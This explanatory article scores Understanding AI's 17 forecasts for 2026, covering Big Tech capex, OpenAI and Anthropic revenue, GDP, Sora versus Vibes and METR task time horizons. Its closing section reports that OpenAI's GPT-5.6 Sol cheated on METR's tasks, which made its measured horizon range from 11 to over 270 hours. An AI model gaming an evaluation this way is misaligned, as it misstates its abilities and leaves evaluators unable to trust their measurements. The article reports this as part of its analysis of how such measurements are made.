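# Timothy B. Lee's annual AI predictions in Understanding AI

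## How the newsletter makes its predictions and how they can be scored

Understanding AI is a Substack newsletter about artificial intelligence by the journalist Timothy B. Lee and his colleague Kai Williams. It has more than 390,000 subscribers. Lee writes about technology and economics, and he has followed self-driving cars closely since 2017. Williams came to the newsletter through the Tarbell Fellowship, a program for aspiring AI journalists.

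Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (2025) came out at the end of December 2025. The newsletter's staff wrote nine of the predictions (five by Lee and four by Williams), and eight guests contributed one each. In their introduction, Lee and Williams say they expect models to keep improving while the economic effects take much longer to arrive. They reject two dramatic views then in circulation, that AI is a bubble about to burst and that the world is close to a "fast takeoff", a rapid, self-reinforcing jump in AI capability that would transform the economy within a few years or less.

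| No. | Prediction for 2026 | Forecaster | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five big tech companies' capital expenditure exceeds $500 billion | Timothy B. Lee | 75% |
| 2 | OpenAI and Anthropic both hit their revenue goals | Timothy B. Lee | 80% |
| 3 | Context windows (how much text a model can process at once) stay around one million tokens | Kai Williams | 80% |
| 4 | US real GDP grows by less than 3.5% | Timothy B. Lee | 90% |
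| 5 | AI models can complete 20-hour software tasks | Kai Williams | 55% |
| 6 | The legal free-for-all of the early AI boom ends | James Grimmelmann, Cornell law professor | 70% |
| 7 | AI causes no catastrophe | Steve Newman, *Second Thoughts* | 90% |
| 8 | Major AI companies stop investing in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools | Andrew Lee, CEO of Tasklet and Lee's brother | 90% |
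| 9 | A Chinese company's robotaxi fleet outgrows Waymo's | Daniel Abreu Marques, *The AV Market Strategist* | 55% |
| 10 | Consumers can buy a fully autonomous car, and the first is not a Tesla | Sophia Tung, *Ride AI* | 75% |
| 11 | Tesla offers the public a truly driverless taxi service in at least one city | Timothy B. Lee | 70% |
| 12 | Text diffusion models, which generate many tokens at once, reach the mainstream | Kai Williams | 75% |
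| 13 | An anti-AI super PAC (a US political committee with no limit on fundraising) raises at least $20 million | Charlie Guo, *Artificial Ignorance* | 70% |
| 14 | News coverage linking AI to suicide triples, but suicides do not | Abi Olvera, *Positive Sum* | 85% |
| 15 | American open-weight models (ones that anyone can download and run) catch up with Chinese ones | Florian Brand, *Interconnects* | 60% |
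| 16 | Meta's AI video app Vibes has more active users than OpenAI's Sora | Kai Williams | 70% |
| 17 | Sora has more active users than Vibes | Timothy B. Lee | 65% |

The percentage in the last column is the confidence score, the probability a forecaster gives to a prediction coming true. Lee and Williams explain that a prediction with 90% confidence "should be right nine times out of ten." All 17 scores are between 55% and 90%. None is below 50% because each forecaster predicted the outcome they thought more likely.

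Many year-end lists don't include such numbers. In *AI predictions for 2025* (2025), for example, Guo gave his own 2024 forecasts letter grades, including an A for predicting that open-source models would catch up to GPT-4. A letter grade shows how a claim turned out but not how sure the forecaster was beforehand, so readers can't tell a confident miss from a cautious one.

Scoring a forecast requires deciding whether it came true, which is called resolving it. The December 2025 post has no separate rules for this, so readers have to rely on the wording of each headline and explanation, and some of that wording is much more precise than the rest. Lee's growth claim is the most exact. He compares the third quarter of 2026 with the third quarter of 2025, and explains in a footnote that fourth-quarter figures usually arrive in late January, too late for a year-end article. Williams's explanation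 narrows his vague-sounding phrase about diffusion models hitting "the mainstream" to at least one established lab releasing such a model for mainstream use. Grimmelmann's claim that the free-for-all will be "definitively over" has no threshold, so two fair-minded readers could look at the same court rulings and disagree about whether it came true.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Counting the correct predictions is the simplest way to score a list, but it treats a wrong prediction made with 55% confidence the same as one made with 90% confidence.

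The Brier score corrects for this. It is the average, over all the claims, of the squared difference between the confidence score, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

A 90% forecast therefore receives a penalty of 0.01 if it is right (the gap is 0.1) and 0.81 if it is wrong (the gap is 0.9), so one miss at 90% adds as much to the total penalty as 81 hits. A 55% forecast receives 0.2025 if right and 0.3025 if wrong, so the outcome makes little difference to the forecaster's score.

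Squaring the gap also removes the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose a forecaster believes a claim has a 70% chance of being true. If she announces 70%, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If she announces 90% to sound bolder, it rises to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81, or 0.25. In general, a forecaster who believes the chance is *p* but announces *q* has an expected penalty of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², which is lowest when she announces what she believes.

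Calibration is a narrower property, the match between stated confidence and how often predictions come true. A well-calibrated forecaster's 70% predictions come true about seven times in ten. The usual check is to group forecasts by confidence and compare each group's success rate with the stated percentage. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful, since anyone can achieve it by giving 50% to a long series of coin flips. The Brier score also rewards moving away from 50% when there is good reason to.

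The table below groups the 17 claims by confidence. The last column gives the expected average penalty if the stated confidence is exactly right.

| Confidence | Number of claims | Cost if true | Cost if false | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 0.0100 | 0.8100 | 0.0900 |
| 85% | 1 | 0.0225 | 0.7225 | 0.1275 |
| 80% | 2 | 0.0400 | 0.6400 | 0.1600 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 |
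| 70% | 4 | 0.0900 | 0.4900 | 0.2100 |
| 65% | 1 | 0.1225 | 0.4225 | 0.2275 |
| 60% | 1 | 0.1600 | 0.3600 | 0.2400 |
| 55% | 2 | 0.2025 | 0.3025 | 0.2475 |

The 17 probabilities add up to 12.55, the expected number of hits. The expected squared errors, counted once per claim, add up to 3.08, and dividing by 17 gives an expected Brier score of 0.181. If the claims are independent, 3.08 is also the variance of the number of hits, which makes the standard deviation 1.76. On these assumptions, the list should produce between 11 and 14 hits about three times in four, and a total of 9 or 16 would not be very surprising.

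The last two claims on the list require a small correction to this arithmetic. Williams gives 70% to Vibes beating Sora and Lee gives 65% to Sora beating Vibes, a disagreement that Lee thought "would be fun to air". Barring a tie, exactly one of them is right, so the pair will yield one hit, although their confidence scores add up to 1.35. Correcting for this lowers the expected total to 12.2 hits and the standard deviation to 1.63. The pair's average Brier score is 0.256 if Vibes wins and 0.306 if Sora wins, both worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% twice. This results from scoring two people who disagree as if they were one forecaster, so it doesn't reflect badly on either of them, but it raises the expected Brier score for the whole list to about 0.19.

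### What 17 results can show

Independence means that the result of one claim carries no information about the others. This assumption is clearly false here, which affects the standard deviation but not the expected number of hits. A collapse in AI investment would endanger Lee's forecasts on both capital spending and revenue. Several claims also depend on an outlook of steady progress with slow economic effects, and they are likely to fail together if that outlook is wrong. These correlations make very good and very bad years more common than a standard deviation of 1.76 implies, and the 17 claims provide less evidence than 17 independent ones would.

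Even 17 independent results would be too few to establish calibration. For example, if the three claims given a 90% chance each really have that chance, all three will come true 73% of the time. If the forecasters are badly overconfident and the real chance of each is 70%, all three will still come true 34% of the time. Seeing all three come true would therefore favor 90% over 70% by only about two to one.

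The list as a whole is little better as a test of calibration. If every confidence score were ten points too high, the expected number of correct predictions would drop from 12.55 to 10.85, which is less than one standard deviation. For a ten-point bias to stand out by two standard deviations, the newsletter would need about 73 independent predictions with a similar spread of confidence, or more than four annual lists. Those results would also describe a group rather than any one forecaster, since the 2026 list has ten forecasters and eight of them made a single prediction.

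Brier scores from small sets of questions are also noisy, which matters when comparing Lee's list with another forecaster's. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a calculation about a tournament between a perfect forecaster and one whose probabilities contain a lot of random error. With 50 questions, about three times as many as on Lee's list, the error-prone forecaster still wins 24% of the time.

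The scores can reveal a serious failure, such as two or three misses on predictions made with 90% confidence, but they are too little evidence to conclude that Lee, Williams or any guest is a good forecaster.

### The Manifold markets

Isaac King opened a market on each of the 17 claims at Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. Each market's price gives a second probability for the claim, estimated collectively by traders. According to a reader's comment under the Understanding AI post, King said he would resolve the markets by whatever the newsletter publishes a year later. This rule is practical, but it means the markets provide no independent verdict. When a claim is loosely worded, traders have to predict how the newsletter will judge it as well as what will happen.

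Traders and forecasters differed on several claims. The gap on 20-hour software tasks surprised the same reader, though another reader soon found a couple of markets at around 50%, and Manifold listed King's at 55% in February 2026, the same as Williams's figure. Resolving this claim poses an unusual problem because it depends on measurements by METR, which estimates how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete at a 50% success rate. Around the time of the post, a separate Manifold market gave a 36% chance that METR's result would be ambiguous.

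The traders also gave the anti-AI super PAC prediction a much lower probability than Guo's 70%. The wording may explain part of the gap. When a reader asked about Public First, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, Guo replied that it would meet his criteria and that "anti-AI" had been "probably too glib of a descriptor". Traders who took the headline literally were betting on a narrower claim than the one Guo meant. That market also had little money in it, so its price deserves less weight than the price in a busier market.

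Traders gave claims that join two conditions lower probabilities than their authors did, and a general argument supports the traders. The probability that two things both happen equals the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first, so it can never exceed the probability of the less likely one. If two conditions are independent and each has a 90% probability, the probability of both is only 81%.

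Tung's forecast succeeds only if some company sells consumers a fully autonomous car in 2026 and the first to do so is not Tesla. If the first condition has an 80% chance, her overall 75% requires about a 94% chance that the company is not Tesla. Olvera's 85% is even more demanding. If her two conditions are independent and equally likely, each needs a probability of about 92%. Lee's revenue forecast also has two parts, since OpenAI and Anthropic must both reach their goals, but requiring both should lower the probability less. Strong demand for AI would help both companies, so success at one makes success at the other more likely.

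The probability given for a compound claim may still be right, since the forecaster may have already allowed for both conditions. But people commonly judge such a claim by how coherent its story is, and adding a plausible detail improves the story while making the claim less likely to be true.

### Forecasts before the 2026 list

The December 2025 list appears to be the newsletter's first set of annual predictions. Understanding AI's *Sitemap* (2025) shows none among the posts of early 2025, and Lee and Williams mention no earlier list to grade.

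Lee had worked with forecasters before, however. In March 2024 he began collaborating with Metaculus, a site where people submit probabilities and earn points for accuracy. *Forecast in the Understanding AI Series With Timothy B. Lee* (christian, 2024), posted on the site's behalf, invited the public to forecast on questions inspired by Lee's writing. The questions reflect Lee's choice of topics, but the probabilities come from Metaculus users and don't measure his own accuracy.

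OpenAI released GPT-5 to the general public on August 7, 2025. Metaculus' *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (2024) records a final median forecast of August 12 from 113 forecasters, five days off. Forecasters could revise their answers as the release approached, which makes that accuracy less impressive. The site's baseline score, which compares the crowd with an uninformed guess over the whole time the question was open, was a modest 11.6.

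Another concerned MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test that was then a standard benchmark for language models. Metaculus' *On January 1, 2025, which frontier AI lab will have a publicly…* (2024) resolved in favor of OpenAI. The 44 forecasters had given Anthropic 26.7% and Google DeepMind 16%, which added about 0.07 and 0.03 to their Brier score.

The series also covered self-driving cars, a longtime subject of Lee's. In November 2024, the median forecast in Metaculus' *On January 1, 2026, in how many US states will Waymo's rider-only…* (2024) was 4.12 states, with half of the crowd's probability between 2.68 and 5.78. The median later rose slightly to 4.24 as more forecasters joined. According to Good Judgment Open's *In how many US metropolitan areas will Waymo One, the commercial ride-hailing…* (2025), a question on a rival forecasting site, Waymo was operating in Austin, Los Angeles,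 Phoenix and San Francisco in May 2025, with Atlanta next. The Metaculus forecast was probably very close, since those five cities are in four states.

Metaculus users were pessimistic about Cruise, General Motors' competitor to Waymo. In about September 2024, answering lbiii's question *On January 1, 2026, will Cruise operate…*, they gave a 24% chance that Cruise would be offering rides without a human driver at the start of 2026. Contrary Research described Cruise's service as suspended in its mid-2025 account of the industry. Unless Cruise resumed service unreported by January 2026, the forecast's squared error was about 0.06.

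Lee had published his view of AI timelines by January 2025. In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, Lee (2025) compared the mood of the AI industry with that of the self-driving industry in 2018. In May 2018, Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo would buy up to 62,000 of its minivans, and Lee was excited because he believed that large-scale commercialization was near. By the time of the 2026 predictions, Waymo's commercial fleet had about 2,500 vehicles, 4% of that number. The comparison serves as a warning about timing, and the 2026 predictions are similarly cautious. But the warning has no date or probability, so it can't be given a Brier score.

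The newsletter is not due to grade its 2026 predictions until the end of December 2026. The posts in its archive from June to early August include no interim grading.

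## Forecasts on AI spending, revenue, economic growth and consumer use

Lee's first forecast gave a 75% chance that Big Tech's capital expenditure would exceed $500 billion in 2026. Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. Lee counts Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle as Big Tech. Together they spent $241 billion in 2024, and when he wrote they were on track to spend more than $400 billion in 2025. Readers can check the forecast without waiting for the newsletter to grade it.

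Many people saw that growth as a bubble. As a share of the economy, tech investment had already exceeded spending on the Apollo program and the Interstate Highway System in their peak years. Lee disagreed because Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had said they were racing to fill orders customers were already placing. He expected capex to grow more slowly than in 2025 but still exceed $500 billion.

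That threshold was fairly low. According to Goldman Sachs, analysts in late 2025 expected annual growth in tech capital spending to slow from 75% to 25% by the end of 2026, and the bank warned that such estimates had been too low before. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, put 2025 spending by the four largest spenders (Lee's five without Oracle) at about $410 billion. Even 25% growth over all of 2026 would have raised that to about $512 billion.

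The four companies passed Lee's threshold by the end of September. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted more than $515 billion of spending in the first nine months of 2026, including over $210 billion in the third quarter. His count includes finance leases, which let a company pay for equipment over time. Counting only cash spent might show that they passed the threshold in October instead, but it would not change the result, because the companies plan to spend far more by December. The table gives their guidance (forecasts issued to investors), as Fitzgerald compiled it.

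| Company | Guidance for 2026, as of January | Guidance for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

If the companies meet this guidance, they will spend another $205 billion to $225 billion in the fourth quarter, and their capex for the year will be 76% to 80% higher than in 2025. Lee's five companies increased their capex by about two-thirds in 2025. Lee was therefore right about the threshold, but growth has not slowed as he predicted.

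### Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic

In his second forecast, Lee gave an 80% chance that OpenAI and Anthropic would both hit their 2026 revenue goals. OpenAI's goal was $30 billion, according to a leaked internal document, and Lee gave Anthropic's as $15 billion. OpenAI expected a little over $13 billion in 2025 and Anthropic about $4.7 billion, so OpenAI had to slightly more than double its revenue and Anthropic had to triple it. Lee thought they could because models had improved so much in 2025 that businesses had plenty left to automate even if the models got no better.

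These goals are for revenue earned over the calendar year. AI companies more often publicize run-rate revenue, also called annualized revenue, which scales up a recent month or quarter to a full year. For a fast-growing company, the run rate is much higher than the revenue earned over the year. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, or $40 billion a year at that pace. Its own annualized figure at the end of September was about $50 billion, while its actual revenue for the first nine months of the year was about $22 billion.

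| Period in 2026 | OpenAI revenue | Anthropic revenue |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | about $5.7 billion | about $4.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Third quarter | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Nine months | about $22.4 billion | about $33.3 billion |
| Goal for the year | $30 billion | $15 billion |

Anthropic passed its annual revenue goal by the middle of the year. Its October filing for a stock market listing reported $16.3 billion in revenue for the first six months, according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. An amended filing in November added the third quarter, when quarterly growth fell from about 144% to about 47%, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Even so, Anthropic had earned more than twice its annual goal with three months left in the year.

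OpenAI's numbers are less certain because they come from reporting on what the company told investors. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives the second- and third-quarter figures, and the reported growth of 18% in the second quarter implies revenue of about $5.7 billion in the first. OpenAI would therefore need about $7.6 billion in the fourth quarter to reach $30 billion, and would miss only if revenue fell by roughly 25% from the third quarter.

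There is no sign of such a fall, though growth seems to have stopped. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI ended November with $50 billion in annualized revenue, about the same as two months earlier. Insiders blamed the weak debut of GPT-6.2. At about $4.2 billion a month, OpenAI's revenue for the year would have passed $30 billion around the end of November and would finish close to $35 billion. This calculation is rough because OpenAI's annualized figure combines subscription income with projected customer usage.

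The $50 billion was also about 20% less than OpenAI had hoped for. Lee's forecast has still almost certainly come true if it is graded against the targets in his explanation, where he names $30 billion and $15 billion and predicts that the companies will hit "these targets". On that reading, a higher goal set later in the year doesn't count. The forecast's headline refers only to "2026 revenue goals", which could complicate the grading because companies revise their goals.

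Comparing the two companies is harder than comparing each with its own goal. Anthropic's revenue includes sales of its models by cloud companies that resell them, according to Dina. With some of its partners, OpenAI records only the portion it receives. Some of Anthropic's lead therefore comes from this difference in accounting.

### A forecast with a range

Lee's forecast has no upper limit, so it would be equally correct if Anthropic earned $15 billion or $50 billion. Ajeya Cotra, who studies and forecasts AI progress, instead gave a central estimate for revenue, so readers can see the size of an error as well as its direction. According to her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she predicted in December 2024 that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI would be about $17 billion in December 2025, and it was about $30.5 billion.

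At first Cotra thought she had misread the question and forecast the three companies' total revenue for 2025, which was very close to her figure of $17 billion. She then realized that she had probably multiplied the survey's 2024 baseline, about $4.5 billion, by the growth she expected. That baseline was annualized, so her forecast was too. The baseline may also have been too low. A friend who looked into it put the 2024 figure at about $6.4 billion, and applying Cotra's growth multiple to that would have given about $24 billion, a much smaller miss.

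Cotra's median forecast for December 2026 is $110 billion, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, and OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion in November. The two companies had therefore reached about $118 billion without xAI, so Cotra's median will probably be slightly too low again, but the result will be well within her range. Lee's two goals add up to $45 billion in annual revenue, and the companies' revenue for the year will be about $83 billion even without fourth-quarter growth.

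### Whether revenue can justify the spending

A reader saw a contradiction between Lee's first two forecasts and asked why the two leading companies were aiming for "a measly 45 billion" between them if corporate America was so excited about AI. A commenter on the Understanding AI post, apparently Lee, replied that going from $15 billion to $30 billion is rapid growth for a company already that large.

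The reader agreed but thought this missed the point. Critics of the boom, such as the writer Ed Zitron, held that AI services would need about $2 trillion in revenue from 2026 through 2030 to justify the rate of capital spending. The reader assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic have half the market, which puts total AI revenue in 2026 at $90 billion, and that this total grows by 50% every year. Revenue over the five years is then 90 × (1 + 1.5 + 1.5² + 1.5³ + 1.5⁴), or about $1.2 trillion, well short of the $2 trillion.

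The 2026 results change the first number in that calculation to $83 billion for the two companies. Under the same assumptions, the market would be about $165 billion and the five-year total about $2.2 trillion, which exceeds the required revenue. But the four biggest spenders now plan at least $720 billion of capex for 2026, compared with the $500 billion that Lee expected five companies to exceed. If the required revenue rises in the same proportion, it is close to $3 trillion, more than the five-year total. The assumption that the two companies have half the market is also only a guess, so the calculation can't settle the argument either way.

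Other evidence is mixed on Lee's argument that companies were building to meet existing demand. Some shortages support it. Microsoft cut its 2026 guidance by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, and Anthropic paid significantly more for short-term computing power than it pays under its long-term deals. But some of the customers are AI companies that have yet to show they can pay for their orders out of profits. Anthropic alone has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

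The strain shows in free cash flow, the cash left after a company pays its operating costs and capex. For the four big spenders combined, it fell to $62 billion over the year to September, down 70% from a year earlier, and in the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Wachter and Wachter (2026) conclude in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the largest US tech firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their investment. Even if demand for data centers in 2026 is real, the investment could still lose money if the prices customers eventually pay don't cover the cost.

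In the same comment thread, Lee seemed to think that OpenAI can largely make a profit when it chooses to. He compared it with Amazon, which lost money for years in the 1990s, and Uber, which did so for a decade, and said OpenAI was giving up short-term profit for growth. He said it would change course when it saw less room to grow or when investors became harder to persuade. His best guess was around 2030, the date in OpenAI's own reported projections.

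A reader objected that free open-weight models were already good enough for most people, so competitors would undercut OpenAI until nobody made money. Lee replied with a list of possible moats, or lasting advantages over competitors. Consumers know ChatGPT and are in the habit of using it, and its many users supply training data that rivals lack. Training may become too expensive for anyone to give frontier models away. OpenAI might also build an advertising business like Google's or sign exclusive deals for data. Lee thought some of these moats would probably hold, but he did not claim that any particular one would.

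Price competition did intensify in 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg story, attributes part of OpenAI's third-quarter recovery to aggressive price cuts. Anthropic reported that lower prices and discounts cost it about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters, but its revenue still grew by $5.4 billion, so the race to the bottom has not arrived. Another developer of expensive closed models overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue, largely by selling to businesses, a market where ChatGPT's hold on consumers gave OpenAI little protection.

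Anthropic's accounts also lend some support to the claim that AI companies can make money. The company had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, close to breaking even on billions in sales. Its net losses were far larger, at $80.7 billion in the first filing Nolan covered, but they are a poor measure of how the business is performing. In the third quarter, at least, most of the net loss was an accounting charge for the rising value of its convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares.

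OpenAI is much further from profit. Its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, although it fell from 150% of revenue to 109%. Landymore cites a Financial Times report that the company was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. Lee thought reluctant investors were one of two things that would push OpenAI toward profit, so his view may be tested well before 2030.

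### Economic growth as a test of fast takeoff

Lee was most confident in his forecast for the economy as a whole. He gave a 90% chance that US real GDP, the country's output adjusted for inflation, would grow by no more than 3.5% between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026.

Lee was arguing against the idea of a fast takeoff. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a widely read series of essays predicting one in 2027. In April 2025, a team of researchers published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which GDP is "ballooning" by the end of 2027. One of the researchers suggested that growth could eventually reach 50% a year. Neither forecast gives a figure for 2026, but Lee reasoned that an economy about to take off should already be growing unusually fast by late 2026. Over the previous decade, growth had exceeded 3.5% only in late 2021 and early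 2022, during the recovery from Covid. Otherwise it had ranged from 1.4% to 3.4%.

News reports usually lead with a different, more volatile number, the change from the previous quarter converted to an annual rate. If output grows by 0.5% in each of three quarters and 1.1% in the fourth, the fourth-quarter rate is about 4.5%, but growth over the year is only 2.6%. A single strong quarter would therefore not prove Lee's forecast wrong.

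Growth below 3.5% in the third quarter of 2026 is weak evidence against a takeoff, because most people who expect one in 2027 would also have predicted it. If a believer gave such growth an 80% chance and a skeptic gave it 95%, seeing it would shift the odds toward the skeptic's view by a factor of only about 1.2. New abilities also take time to spread through the economy, as Lee stresses, so a very capable model released in the summer might not affect output until much later. Growth above 3.5% could come from tax cuts or a rebound from a bad year rather than from AI.

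GDP also counts data center construction, whether or not anyone finds a profitable use for the data centers. Lee expected the construction to add a fraction of one percent, too little to push growth outside its normal range.

AI spending adds less to GDP than the amount spent because some of it goes to imports. GDP measures what a country produces, so when a company buys an imported server, statisticians add the purchase to investment and subtract the same amount as an import. If $70 of every $100 spent on a data center goes to foreign suppliers, GDP rises by $30. Equipment is a large part of data center spending. Google said servers and networking gear made up about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter.

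Others give AI spending a much larger role in the economy than Lee does. Axios' *AI's $1 trillion risk keeps growing* (2026), for example, described it as propping up both the stock market and the economy. Lee agreed that data center construction had supported the economy in 2025, but he thought the effect was modest. If he was right, growth above 3.5% would require a surge in another part of the economy. Such surges are rare, so his forecast has probably come true, but that depends on the official third-quarter figure.

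### Sora against Vibes

In the last two forecasts, the newsletter's writers disagree about a consumer product. In the fall of 2025, OpenAI and Meta each released a service for sharing short AI-generated videos. OpenAI's Sora quickly reached the top of Apple's App Store, helped by a feature for making deepfakes of one's friends. Meta's Vibes, which is part of the Meta AI app, did poorly at first, and that app ranked around 75th.

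By December the Meta AI app ranked above Sora, reversing their earlier order. Vibes had reached two million daily users in mid-November. Williams expected this to continue and gave a 70% chance that Vibes would have more active users than Sora in a year. He found Sora's recommendations clumsy and thought Meta was very good at building social products.

Lee gave Sora a 65% chance of becoming popular, even though the app had not held his attention. OpenAI had just signed a deal with Disney, exclusive for its first year, that would let users appear in videos with Disney's characters. Lee thought people would care much more about a scene with Luke Skywalker than about a fake video of themselves, if OpenAI gave them something better than an empty text box. He apparently didn't think popularity would make Sora important. In the comments he agreed that it did "not seem very valuable" and named coding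 agents and research tools as uses of AI that were already valuable.

Williams's 70% for Vibes and Lee's 65% for Sora can't both be right. If Vibes has a 70% chance of winning, Sora has at most 30%, less than half of Lee's figure. Someone who accepted both numbers would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if Vibes wins and 65 cents for a similar ticket on Sora. Only one ticket can pay out, so the buyer would lose 35 cents whichever wins. Williams and Lee each avoid this loss because each holds only one of the two views. A reader who trusts them equally should average Williams's 70% for Vibes with the 35% that Lee's forecast implies, which gives 52.5%, slightly better than even.

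Neither writer defined an active user, and daily and monthly counts could favor different apps. Many people open the Meta AI app to use its chatbot without ever looking at Vibes, so the app's total audience and App Store rank don't show how many people use Vibes. Unless one of the services has closed by the end of 2026, choosing a winner will require user figures for Vibes alone, covering the same period as Sora's.

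## Forecasts on model capabilities and developer tools

Williams was least sure of his programming prediction, giving a 55% chance that AI models would be able to complete software tasks that take a person 20 hours. The forecast comes true if the best model's time horizon reaches 20 hours. Time horizon is METR's term for the length of task that a model completes half the time.

### How METR measures a time horizon

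For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt its tasks as quickly as they can. Most tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can score the answers. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which one very slow attempt doesn't distort much. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR checks the runs for cheating.

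Next, METR fits a curve of the agent's chance of success against the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. One way to write the curve is *P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ), where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon, and *k* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *P* is one half. If *k* is 1, a model with a five-hour horizon still succeeds at 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%, of 20-hour tasks. A few successes at that length are therefore not enough to fulfill Williams's forecast.

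The horizon describes how hard the work is, and AI agents usually finish it several times faster than people do. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks near its horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

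### From five hours to twenty

When Williams made his forecast, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, 4 hours 49 minutes according to Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier*. Anthropic had released the model in late November 2025, about 13 months before the end of 2026. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(13/*d*) over those 13 months.

| Doubling time | Growth in 13 months | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
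|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.6 times | 17.5 hours |
| 196 days (6.4 months) | 4.1 times | 19.5 hours |
| 4 months | 9.5 times | 46 hours |

The doubling time since 2019 is usually rounded to seven months. In January, METR (2026) estimated it at 196 days, a pace that leads almost exactly to Williams's threshold of 20 hours. For recent models, the doubling time is closer to four months. The slower trend alone made 20 hours about an even bet, and any weight on the faster one should have raised the odds, so 55% looks cautious, as does the roughly 50% estimate from Manifold's traders.

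The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If the true value was at the top of that range, the model had already passed 20 hours, but if it was at the bottom, the time horizon would have to double every 3.8 months to reach 20 hours in time.

Equal proportional increases in task length may not be equally hard for AI, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, but rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A trend that includes the 2-to-30-minute range could make going from 5 hours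 to 20 look easier than it is.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) recalls Ajeya Cotra's January forecast for the end of 2026, which had a median horizon of 24 hours, a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. If her uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, her forecast implies about a 63% chance of a horizon of at least 20 hours, a little higher than Williams's estimate.

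Cotra changed her mind within weeks. In February, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, no longer thought it plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Her new guess was a time horizon of more than 100 hours.

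### METR's measurements in 2026

| Reported | Model | 50% time horizon | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours (95% interval) |
| June | GPT-5.6 Sol | no robust figure | 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours |
| November | GPT-6 Astra | about a working week | human times are mostly estimates |

The range for Opus 4.6 is wide because METR had few long tasks. In January, METR had expanded its collection to 228 tasks and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. But only five take 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so its tests could no longer settle a forecast about 20 hours.

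With so few long tasks, small decisions in the analysis make a large difference. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons, lowering some by up to 20%. A 20% cut would turn a 24-hour result into a 19-hour one.

Cheating caused an even bigger problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on tasks in METR's tests. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Some traders on Manifold had expected METR to call its result ambiguous, which is more or less what happened with this model.

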